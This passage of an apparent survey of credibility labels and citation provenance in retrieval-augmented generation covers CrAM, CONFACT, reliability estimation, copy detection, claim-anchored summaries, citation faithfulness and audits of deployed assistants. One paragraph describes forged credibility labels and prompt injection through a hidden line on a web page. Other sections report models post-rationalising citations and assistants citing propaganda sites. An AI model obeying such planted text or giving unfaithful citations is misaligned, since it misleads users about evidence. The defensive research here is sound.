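| LLaMA-2-13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
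| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 43.0% | 27.9% | Not trained |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% | Not trained |

Much of the gain from training came from practice at answering the questions rather than from learning to use credibility labels. The researchers also trained LLaMA-2-7B on the same questions without labels or explanations. With labels in the prompt, that version scored 38.3%, so this training accounts for 17 of the 23 points between the untrained model and the fully trained one. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, this training added nothing and the full method added 13 points.

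The news test also made the labels easy to use, because the researchers rated every fake article as unreliable and every real one as reliable. A reader who knew this could have ignored the fake articles, yet the best model still missed more than a third of the questions.

### CrAM: changing the model's attention

*CrAM*, or Credibility-aware Attention Modification (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses credibility scores without training the model. A different team developed REAL. A model's layers contain attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Each head does this with weights that add up to 1. CrAM reduces the weights on documents with low scores, but only in the heads that contribute most to spreading misinformation. It identifies these heads in four steps.

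1. The model receives a question, several good documents and one false document. CrAM records the probability P₀ of the wrong answer that the false document supports.
2. CrAM sets one head's weights on the false document to zero and records the new probability P₁.
3. The head's contribution to the error is P₀ − P₁.
4. CrAM repeats this for every head, averages the results over 100 questions and ranks the heads.

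Another 100 questions determine how many of the top heads to change. When a new question arrives, CrAM turns each document's credibility score into a factor between 0 and 1:

factor = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

The chosen heads multiply their weights on a document by its factor, then rescale all the weights so they add up to 1 again. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its weight on a false document, 0.3 on the good documents and 0.2 on the question. If the false document has a factor of 0 and the rest have a factor of 1, the new weights are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

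The lowest-scored document always gets a factor of 0, however good it is. If four documents score 9 and a fifth scores 8, the chosen heads give the fifth no attention, just as they would if it scored 1. The method therefore works best when the retrieved documents include a clearly bad one, as they did in the tests.

The researchers tested Qwen1.5-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each prompt contained four Wikipedia passages and one article that GPT-3.5 had written in support of a wrong answer. In the ideal setting, every Wikipedia passage had a credibility score of 10 and every false article had a score of 1. In the other setting, GPT-3.5 read the documents and assigned the scores. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for ideal scores and the second for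 GPT-3.5's.

| Model | Four good passages only | False article added, no scores | Scores in the prompt | CrAM | Low-scored documents deleted (GPT-3.5's scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3 | 25.0 | 27.4, 29.7 | 52.9, 52.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 62.5 | 28.0 | 23.1, 20.5 | 59.9, 56.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 64.3 | 36.8 | 53.5, 49.5 | 64.4, 62.2 | 57.7 |

Llama2-13B answered 50.4% of the questions correctly with no documents, but only 28.0% when it read four good passages and one false one. Adding the credibility scores to the prompt greatly improved Llama3-8B's accuracy but reduced Llama2-13B's. CrAM restored most of the lost accuracy in all three models.

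Replacing the ideal scores with GPT-3.5's lowered CrAM's results by 0.8 to 3.7 points on TriviaQA and by 6.0 to 8.5 points on Natural Questions. Across both sets of questions, CrAM with GPT-3.5's scores was only 1.4 to 4.5 points better than deleting the low-scored documents. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a usable score rather than from the way CrAM applies it.

The paper doesn't compare CrAM with deletion in the ideal setting, but its figures allow the comparison, because deleting every false article leaves the four good passages. On TriviaQA, CrAM did slightly worse than deletion for two models and equally well for the third. On Natural Questions, it did better by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Deng, Wang and colleagues suggest that results like these occur because some false articles mention the correct answer while denying it ("not Roentgen, but Einstein"). A model that reads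 such an article at low weight may pick up the right name from it. This would not help with misinformation that never mentions the correct answer.

Choosing which heads to change mattered most for Llama3-8B. When the researchers changed all 1,024 of its heads, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 36.9% to 22.4%. The other two models lost at most 4.1 points on either dataset. CrAM requires access to a model's internal calculations, so only the companies that run closed models such as GPT or Claude could use it on those models.

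### CONFACT: real pages and rated news outlets

In both studies, a low rating meant that a document was false, but real outlets are less consistent. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ratings on pages that Google returned for real claims. In one example, the Iranian agency Mehr News reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake.

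To build their dataset, CONFACT, the researchers took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the researchers collected the top ten Google results for it. GPT-4 then judged whether each page supported or refuted the claim, once from the web address alone, once from the text, and once after giving its reasons, and the researchers used the majority verdict. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims. Human annotators checked pairs of opposing pages and confirmed a conflict for 287 of these claims.

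The source ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. For outlets it doesn't cover, a second version of the system had a language model research the publisher and write a short assessment. The researchers used this information to remove pages from weak sources, adjust the ranking of passages, or give the model a description of the source beside each passage.

The next table covers the 287 human-confirmed conflicts. The correct answer is "no" for 82% of them, so a system that always answered "no" would be 82% accurate. The table therefore gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each answer, then averages the two results so that "yes" and "no" count equally. In cells with two figures, the first is the result with only the website's ratings, and the second is the result with the automatic assessments added.

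| Model | No background | Weak sources removed | Ranking adjusted | Background in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 63.8 | 63.0, 58.7 | 60.5, 64.2 | 66.5, 68.1 |
| Qwen-2 | 67.8 | 67.8, 65.7 | 61.7, 66.1 | 68.1, 68.1 |
| Mistral | 67.9 | 68.2, 66.3 | 64.1, 67.9 | 69.8, 70.8 |

Adding background to the prompt raised scores by 0.3 to 2.7 points with the website's ratings and by at most 4.3 points with the automatic assessments. The paper's text reports a 10-point gain for Llama-3.1 on the larger set of 611 claims, but its results table shows gains of 1.8 and 3.2 points when the model answers directly. When the models reasoned before answering, the website's ratings added 0.6 points for Llama-3.1, 3.4 for Qwen-2 and 4.5 for Mistral on the human-confirmed conflicts.

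Removing sources hardly helped, and it did harm when it relied on the automatic assessments. Putting the same assessments in the prompt did no harm, presumably because the model still had the passage and could discount the rating. Adjusting the ranking usually lowered the scores. Ge and colleagues point out that a credible source may not contain the most relevant evidence, so favouring credible outlets in the ranking can push the passage that answers the question off the list.

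These gains are far smaller than CrAM's. The studies used different models and scores, so their results can't be compared directly, but the ratings also contained much less information. CrAM's ideal scores showed which document was false, whereas a single rating of the BBC applies to thousands of articles.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

No website rates every source, so several methods estimate reliability from how often sources agree. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, have a model answer a set of test questions from each source separately. All sources start with a weight of 1, and the method then repeats these steps until the weights settle:

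1. For each question, choose the answer with the largest total weight behind it.
2. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the chosen ones.
3. Set its new weight to N × reliability − 1, where N is the number of sources.

For a new question, the system consults the four most reliable sources that have something relevant and takes a weighted vote. In the hardest test, seven of the nine sources were right only 10% of the time and the other two were right 90% of the time. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, accuracy was 32.7% with a plain majority vote and 55.8% with the weighted vote, the same as with a vote that used the true reliabilities.

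The method could succeed with so many bad sources because they rarely agreed. The researchers built each source independently and drew an unreliable source's errors at random from nine wrong answers. Each source covered only 60% of the questions. On average, the right answer got 1.5 votes per question: 1.08 from the two good sources and 0.42 from the seven bad ones. Another 3.8 votes from the bad sources went to wrong answers, but each of the nine wrong answers got only 0.42 of them. If the seven had copied their errors from one another, all 3.8 votes would have gone to the same wrong answer.

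Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give a small example of how copying defeats a vote. Five sources list where five researchers work. Source 1 is right about everyone. Source 4 copies Source 3 exactly, and Source 5 copies it with one change. The last row below applies the method of Hwang and colleagues to this example. (UW is the University of Washington, UWisc the University of Wisconsin and MSR Microsoft Research.)

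| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suciu | UW | MSR | UW | UW | UWisc | UW |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW | UW (wrong) |
| Balazinska | UW | UW | UW | UW | UW | UW |
| Dalvi | Yahoo! | Yahoo! | UW | UW | UW | UW (wrong) |
| Dong | AT&T | Google | UW | UW | UW | UW (wrong) |
| Actually correct | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
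| Estimated reliability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | |

The estimate ranks the only fully accurate source fourth out of five, and repeating the steps doesn't correct this. The new weights are 1, 0, 4, 4 and 3, so "UW" beats "Google" for Halevy by 11 to 1 instead of 3 to 2. Without the two copies, Sources 1 and 2 outvote Source 3 on Halevy and Dalvi, and Source 1 ranks first or ties for first, however the three-way tie over Dong is broken.

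Hwang and colleagues also tried their method on real claims by two politicians and on posts from a social media account, using Google News for the cross-checks. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the actual shares of true statements, which were 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. News reports about prominent politicians are plentiful and often include fact-checks, but the researchers expect specialised topics to be harder because few sources cover them.

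*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility from similarity of meaning instead of matching answers. It turns each retrieved document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives higher scores to documents that lie closer to the others. Scaling attention by these scores raised accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 10.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half the documents are unreliable.

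Copies are a worse problem for this method, because it assumes that the squared distance between two documents equals the sum of their squared distances from an unseen true document. The distance between two identical copies is zero, so both must be at zero distance from the true document. The credibility score is 1 divided by this distance, so a press release posted on two websites would get an infinite score, the best possible.

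### Detecting copies

Database researchers worked on detecting copying well before RAG. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare the problem to marking a multiple-choice test, where two pupils who give the same wrong answers have probably copied, while the same right answers may only mean that both studied. In the example above, Sources 3 and 4 share three wrong employers, which is a much stronger sign of copying than sharing the right one for Balazinska.

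But a program can use this clue only if it knows which answers are wrong, which is what it is trying to find out. Some methods therefore alternate between estimating the truth and detecting copies, using each result to update the other. *Data Fusion* (2015) reports that copy detection significantly improved accuracy in a case study. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), the clue fails when sources copy from a good source, since they then share few errors. Copying is also harder to detect when sources copy only part of their material or are slow to update it.

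Recent systems ask language models to trace the evidence directly. A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has the grader group an agent's cited sources by "evidence root", meaning the interview, experiment or dataset their support comes from. The agent passes only if its sources have at least two different roots, so five websites carrying the same press release would count as one root.

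*Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows from the Islamic tradition of judging a report by its chain of transmitters. Its system raises a claim's grade when an independent chain supports the claim. In one trial, it raised the grade in all 603 cases, but the two sources were English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, which are both Wikimedia projects. In a stricter trial with texts by different authors and publishers, it raised the grade in all 104 cases. The paper acknowledges that it did not test chains that were naturally weak from the start.

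### Rating the source or the claim

The main objection to credibility labels is that they rate a source, while the user needs to know how well the evidence supports a particular claim. In the filter report, the table and the phrase "the safest filter on sale" would both carry the company's rating, so CrAM would reduce attention to both by the same factor. The university's page would get a high rating even though it only repeats the company's figure. If an unknown hobbyist tested the filter and published every measurement, a system that removes low-rated sources would discard the data.

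Labels that combine several qualities are even less informative. In their tests, Pan and colleagues first rated a document by relevance and date, then labelled it with the lower of that rating and its source's rating. A low label could therefore mean that an article was fake, or that it was reliable but out of date or off topic, and users can't find out which from a model that is given only the label.

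Even a source's own record is more than one number. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* derives how far a report should shift the odds of the reported answer against a rival:

factor = r ÷ (1 − r) × 1 ÷ q

Here r is how often the source is right, and q is the share of its errors that would take this particular form if the rival answer were true. The factor of 81 in the earlier example of a source that is right 90% of the time depends on its errors being spread evenly over nine wrong answers (q = 1/9). If all its errors took this form, q would be 1 and the factor would be only 9. For a company whose mistakes always favor its own filter, q is 1 when it reports a good result and small when it reports a bad one. The bad report therefore deserves far more weight, which a single rating for the company can't express.

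One argument for source ratings is that readers can't check most evidence for themselves. Even the filter table is useful only if the company reported it honestly, and the company's past record is some evidence of whether it did. When a claim comes with no evidence, the source may be all a reader has to judge it by.

Checking the content can't fully replace source ratings either, because models don't always act on their own checks. In one set of logic problems in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models were given wrong answers and adopted 93–100% of the ones they had correctly rejected in a separate test.

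Both points can be right because they require separate pieces of information. A useful note on the 90% figure would state that the company tested 40 units and that nobody else has repeated the test. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) audits search assistants in a similar way, recording whether a source supports a statement separately from the source's relationship to the subject, such as a commercial interest.

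Other designs from 2026 also work with individual claims. *ArbGraph* (2026) extracts claims from the retrieved documents, gives each a credibility score and updates the scores by comparing claims that conflict. It prioritizes conflicts between credible claims with similar scores, and holds back an update when the evidence is insufficient. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) keeps a pair of conflicting facts in the prompt with an "unresolved" marker if it can't resolve the conflict. It stores rejected facts separately with the passages they came from, so an auditor can see what the system left out. Scoring each claim avoids giving the table and the slogan the same rating, but the score still needs a sound basis, and one based on agreement between claims would be as vulnerable to copies as the methods above.

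### Mistaken and forged labels

Credibility ratings can come from human annotators, a ratings website or a language model, and each has its own errors. People tend to trust familiar kinds of outlet. CONFACT's annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. The website Media Bias/Fact Check flagged 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, but the annotators considered 69.8% of those trustworthy. The website's ratings are also judgements, and they don't cover every outlet. A language model can rate any page, but its ratings may be higher for pages with a confident style or a claim to be official.

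Ratings also become outdated. Hwang and colleagues note that a reliable account may start spreading false information after someone hacks it. Their system estimates reliability in advance, so it would keep rating the account as reliable until the next update. An attacker could exploit this by building a good record on questions that are easy to check and then lying about one that is hard to check.

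A page's author can forge a label in the prompt by writing "credibility: high" on the page, and most of the models that Shapira and colleagues tested barely distinguished a reported tool result from a real one. To reduce the risk, a developer can have the retrieval program assign the label from a verified web address or signature, put it outside the document's text, and remove anything in the text that imitates it. CrAM's scores never appear as text, so a page can't overwrite them directly. But if a language model assigns the scores after reading the page, the page's author can still tailor the text to raise its score.

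Credibility labels also differ from markings that identify a passage as untrusted data. Developers use these markings against prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions meant for the model, such as a hidden line on the filter page telling assistants to recommend the product. The marking means the model should not obey commands in the passage, but it doesn't indicate whether the passage is true. A laboratory's report should carry the marking even if its measurements are excellent, because someone may have tampered with the page. The claim "Ours is the safest filter on sale" contains no instruction, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection could let it through without a warning that it lacks evidence.

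## Trials of systems that tie each statement to a passage

Some developers attach a short passage from the documents to every statement in an answer, rather than rating whole sources, so that the user can check each statement. In one trial, this made checking more than three times as fast. But an attached passage only shows that the statement appears in a document. The document may give no evidence for it, as is often the case with advertisements.

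### Quotations that software can find

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) presents CAMS, a system that summarises several news articles about the same event. CAMS records where each claim comes from before it writes the summary, whereas most summarising systems write first and then cite whole articles or paragraphs.

1. A language model splits each article into single claims. For each one it returns the claim in its own words, a verbatim quotation and the article's number. The claim must make sense by itself, so the model replaces words such as "it" with names.
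2. Ordinary software searches the article for the quotation. If there is no exact match, it accepts the closest stretch of text with a similarity of at least 0.85. If there is none, it drops the claim.
3. The system groups claims from different articles that mean the same thing, and marks claims that contradict each other.
4. It selects groups that seem important, that their own quotations support, and that don't repeat one another.
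5. The language model writes the summary from the selected claims and ends every sentence with the numbers of the groups it used.
6. A separate model checks each sentence against its quotations. The system tries up to two repairs and deletes any sentence that still fails.

The model quotes the text instead of giving a position in it because models miscount positions and a program can easily check a copied string. Every sentence in the summary therefore links to a passage that exists in the source, even when the models make mistakes in other steps.

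CAMS uses entailment models to check separately whether that text supports the sentence. A passage entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is. Guan stresses that the system guarantees the link to the text but can only make entailment more likely. In a check of the first two steps, the software located 97% of the quotations, but 10% of the claims did not follow from their quotation. The model also filled in a wrong name, time or place in 12% of claims. After later filtering, 94% of claims followed from their quotations, up from 90%.

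### Quotations from the filter report

The table shows what should happen to four claims about the water filter. The last one comes from a model's parametric knowledge.

| Claim | Quotation | Found? | Entailed? | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter removes 90% of the lead in tap water | "Our filter removes 90% of the lead in tap water" | Yes | Yes | The company's test of 40 units |
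| A university has confirmed the 90% figure | "A university has confirmed this result" | Yes | Yes, read with the sentences before it | Nothing beyond the company's test |
| The filter is the safest on sale | "Ours is the safest filter on sale" | Yes | Yes | None |
| The cartridge needs replacing every few months | None | No, so the claim is dropped | | |

The system would remove the advice about cartridges because the report doesn't contain it. But the "safest" claim would pass every check. Its quotation is exact, and its entailment score should be close to the maximum because the claim and the quotation are nearly the same sentence. The 90% claim would score no higher, although 40 measurements support it.

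Grouping claims could make this problem worse. If the collection also contained the university's page, CAMS would merge the page's 90% claim with the company's and cite both documents. The selection step treats a claim as more important when more documents contain it, so the copy would make the figure more likely to reach the summary, where the reader would see two citations for a single test.

A better claim to extract would be "The company calls its filter the safest on sale", which the same quotation entails. The model would have to add the speaker, because a company's own web page rarely includes the words "the company claims". News articles often name the speaker. In one of Guan's examples, a company blamed an impurity in a medicine on a supplier, while US investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant. CAMS marked the two accounts as contradictory. An ordinary model's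 summary of the same articles linked the impurity to the supplier and left out the investigators' account.

### Results and costs of claim-anchored summaries

Three annotators judged 255 claims from each of three systems. The systems included an ordinary model that cited passages and Attribute First, an earlier method that selects short stretches of text before writing.

| System | Claims fully supported by the cited text | Time to check a claim | Cited text per claim | Relative cost |
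|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 68% | 31 seconds | 95 tokens | 1 |
| Attribute First | 82% | 14 seconds | 34 tokens | 2.5 |
| CAMS | 89% | 9 seconds | 22 tokens | 8 |

Most of the time saved probably comes from shorter citations, since Attribute First already cut the time by more than half. The annotators had to judge whether the cited text established the claim by itself, and they could not open the rest of the article. They would therefore have accepted "safest", as well as a quotation that the article withdrew in the next sentence.

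CAMS had a larger advantage when the support for a statement was spread over several articles. It found 64% of the relevant sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First. On 245 news stories whose sources disagreed, CAMS presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the ordinary model.

A summary took 75 seconds instead of 10. Guan calculates that the system saves time overall once a reader checks about three claims, but the calculation counts a second of computer time the same as a second of the reader's time. The system also depends on how well the model copies quotations. With Llama-3.1-70B in place of Claude Opus 4.8, the share of quotations that the software could locate fell from 97% to about 90%. All the tests used English news.

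### Passages that reproduce an answer

A quotation can be accurate and still be too short to justify an answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a test for this. They work with journalists who want to extract the names of officers involved in the use of force from thousands of police files, one of them 35 pages long. A passage counts as verifiable provenance if it meets this condition:

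model's answer from the passage alone = model's answer from the whole document

The same model answers the same question again, this time with only the cited evidence, and the two answers must agree in meaning but can differ in wording. This reverses Deng and colleagues' deletion test.

Models did badly at naming such passages themselves. The researchers gave each model a question, its answer and the numbered sentences of the document, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. Across five sets of questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia, contracts and medical texts, the chosen sentences reproduced the answer 65% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The average failure rate was a little over a third. The paper's summary says roughly half were not verifiable, which fits only Gemini. All three models are now old.

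The researchers' own system, BLIP, searches for a passage in two phases.

1. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a search that repeatedly halves the range.
2. It then removes sentences from the remaining text, keeping each removal only if the answer stays the same. It stops when it can't remove any single sentence without changing the answer.

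The final passage was 3% to 11% of the document, depending on the question set. For scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, it was around 300 tokens long. Finding the passage cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question, so the total cost slightly more than doubled. The paper's reported accuracy is 100% by construction, because the method keeps only text that reproduces the answer.

A stricter test used questions about tables, where the researchers knew which rows the answer depended on. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96–100% of the questions, compared with 58–83% for the models naming their own sources. In a user study, eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by an ordinary search. The study did not report whether the passages helped participants catch wrong answers.

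### Passages that satisfy a model but not a person

A passage that lets the model reproduce its answer may not be enough evidence for a person. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model asked when a scientific paper appeared, which might reproduce the right year from a reference-list entry for a different paper from that year. The method can also return a useless passage for a calculation. If the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model can reproduce the answer from the number 3 alone.

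The filter report has both problems. If a user asks whether this is the safest filter on sale and the model answers "yes", the sentence "Ours is the safest filter on sale" is enough to reproduce that answer. The user would do better to ask whether the report gives any evidence for the claim. The right answer is "no", but nearly any sentence in the report would reproduce it, because none contains the missing comparison. The user has to read the whole report to confirm that the evidence is missing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that minimal passages are less useful for questions that involve negation.

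As in the deletion test, a model that already knows the answer may give it even when shown an irrelevant sentence or no text at all. Even a good passage shows only that the model could have answered from it. The model may have used something else when it had the whole document.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate these possibilities. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct and the document also helped cause the model to write the statement. For example, a model may write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a document that agrees. Its citation is correct but unfaithful, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. If the model only looks for a matching word, it might cite a document about Berlin's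 nightlife, and the citation would be incorrect as well as unfaithful.

An unfaithful citation gives the wrong provenance for an answer, even when the cited document supports it. This matters little to someone who opens the document and finds good support. Wallat and colleagues argue that it matters in law and medicine, where it can be hard to judge whether a complex document supports a statement. It also matters to anyone who checks only a few citations. If the model adds citations after writing its statements, a correct citation is poor evidence that the model is working from the documents, and its next statement may come from memory alone. Asking the model whether it used a document does not solve this, because Afendulev and colleagues found that its report may reflect only that a relevant document was available.

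Answers don't show which document the model used, so researchers have to change the documents and see whether the citation changes. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats and improves a test by Wallat and colleagues.

1. A model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of these sentences and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
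3. They ask the question again and check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

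A citation might also move for other reasons, so they subtract a control:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the added words − share citing it without them

The trial covered the original Qwen model and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using rewards for correct final answers. All four models received the same passages, and the table gives the models' attributable rates.

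| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations noticeably more stable. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

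The control made no difference to these figures, because without the added words the model repeats its first answer. It mattered a great deal in another version, where the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the added words, the original model cited that passage somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited. With them, it did so in 79–90% of cases, which would look like severe post-rationalisation without the control.

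### What moving citations can show

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. Their counts for the original model give 145 out of 1,123, or about one in eight. Either figure is better read as the share of citations that move when four copied words are added to another passage. A citation that moves may still be faithful, because the copied words may make the altered passage partly support the answer, as "Heath Ledger plays the" does in a passage that already mentions the Joker. A citation that stays in place may be unfaithful, because the model may have written the answer from memory and then matched it to the right article. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower.

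The same caution applies to the figure of up to 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported with Command R+, an older and much larger model. Khan and Bhuyan say the test had no control and counted only answers in which the copied words reappeared.

Citations can still be correct when a system adds them after writing the text. Guan tested a version of CAMS that wrote the summary from the same claims but looked for citations only once it had finished. An entailment model accepted 79% of this version's citations, against 84% of the full system's, and 11% of this version's sentences had no citation. Recording the source first therefore did more to ensure that every sentence had a citation than to make the citations correct.

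### Nanopublications

Unlike these designs, nanopublications have a separate place for the evidence behind a claim. A nanopublication is a small record that expresses a single statement in a form software can process. The table shows how someone might fill in its three parts for two claims from the filter report.

| Part | The 90% claim | The "safest" claim |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The filter removes 90% of the lead | The filter is the safest on sale |
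| Provenance | The company's test of 40 units | A statement on the company's website |
| Publication information | Who created this record, and when | The same |

A reader who sees the parts side by side can tell that one claim rests on a test and the other only on the company's word. A summary is also less likely to lose the source, because software can copy the whole record. But the format doesn't guarantee good provenance. The company could enter "confirmed by a university", and the record would still be valid.

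No published trial seems to have compared how language models handle nanopublications and ordinary prose. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose ledger was not clearly better than a plain paragraph until they added a weighting rule. A model reading nanopublications may also need such a rule.

### Matching answers with claims and evidence

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows researchers the claims in a set of scientific papers and the evidence given for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the claims from every paper in advance. When a user asks a question, the system answers it, splits the answer into claims and matches them with those in the papers. Users can click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim from a paper and its evidence. The interface also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary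 citations can't show.

The sentences the system labels as evidence may not support the claim. The system first collects sentences from the paper that are similar in meaning to the claim, and a language model later picks the ones most relevant to the question. In the filter report, the sentence most similar to "the filter is the safest on sale" is the company's own slogan. The row of measurements for unit 17 is part of the evidence that the filter removes 90% of the lead, but it has little in common with that claim. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mislead when the papers contain unsupported claims.

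They tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two texts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One text compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one task and an interface with ordinary source links for the other. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the text people changed:

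reliance = 1 − (number of word edits ÷ length of the longer version)

A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing except minor words, which the researchers ignored. The other scores in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7, except usability, for which the paper gives only an average.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
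| Reliance on its text | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

PaperTrail lowered trust, but participants kept about as much of the model's text as before. Time pressure is a likely reason. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and each answer took around 90 seconds. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the interface cluttered. The study excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed it, some because slow responses had kept them from engaging with the system. The remaining participants may therefore have been unusually patient.

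With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in reliance. The number of edits is a crude measure, because deleting one false sentence may improve a text more than rewording a whole paragraph. The researchers did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so it is unknown whether participants distrusted the weak claims more than the sound ones, or whether PaperTrail made them warier of everything the model wrote.

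## Audits of deployed assistants

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents and wrote the prompt. A deployed assistant also has to search the web, select pages and display its sources, and the company that runs it can change how it does this at any time. Outside auditors question these products as an ordinary user would, then examine the answers. They learn what users receive, but can seldom tell why the assistant produced it.

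### Source credibility and groundedness

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) audited ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and with GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat. It used 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs in various countries. One claim was that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA.

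They used six prompts for each claim, three worded as if from a user who wanted to check it and three as if from a user who believed it and wanted to know more. This gave 600 conversations per assistant. A program typed the prompts into each assistant's ordinary web page, with web search switched on.

The researchers scored the sources and the answers separately. They took the source ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the website that also supplied the CONFACT ratings, and added their own categories, such as government sites (credible) and social media (mixed).

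credibility rate = sources rated "mostly factual" or better ÷ all rated sources

non-credibility rate = sources rated "low", "very low" or "satire" ÷ all rated sources

Llama 3.3 70B split each answer into single statements. For each statement, a search program found the five most relevant passages in the cited pages, and Llama judged whether they supported it.

groundedness = statements that any cited source supports ÷ statements checked

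Credible groundedness counts only support from credible sources.

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credibility rate | Non-credibility rate | Groundedness | Credible groundedness | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 3.5% |
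| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 4% |

Perplexity scored best on every measure, but the other assistants' rankings differed between credibility rate and groundedness. GPT-5 had the lowest credibility rate but the second-highest groundedness, while Qwen Chat had the second-highest credibility rate but the lowest groundedness.

About 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were non-credible, but it cited 20 sources per answer, so about one answer in seven included at least one disinformation site. The war in Ukraine accounted for 129 of the 337 disinformation citations across all four assistants, and about three-quarters of those 129 led to Russian propaganda outlets.

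In 58 of its conversations, GPT-5 switched automatically to a mode in which it reasons before answering. Its credibility rate was 85.8% in these conversations and 69.8% in the rest. Since the system determined which conversations used this mode, differences between the questions in the two groups may account for some of the gap.

GPT-4o cited non-credible sources slightly more often for users who believed the claim (2.7%) than for users who wanted to check it (1.8%), but the margins of error overlap. The paper's significance tests don't settle whether the difference is real, because the figures printed for the two kinds of user repeat those from the comparisons between assistants, apparently by mistake.

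### Answers grounded in unreliable sources

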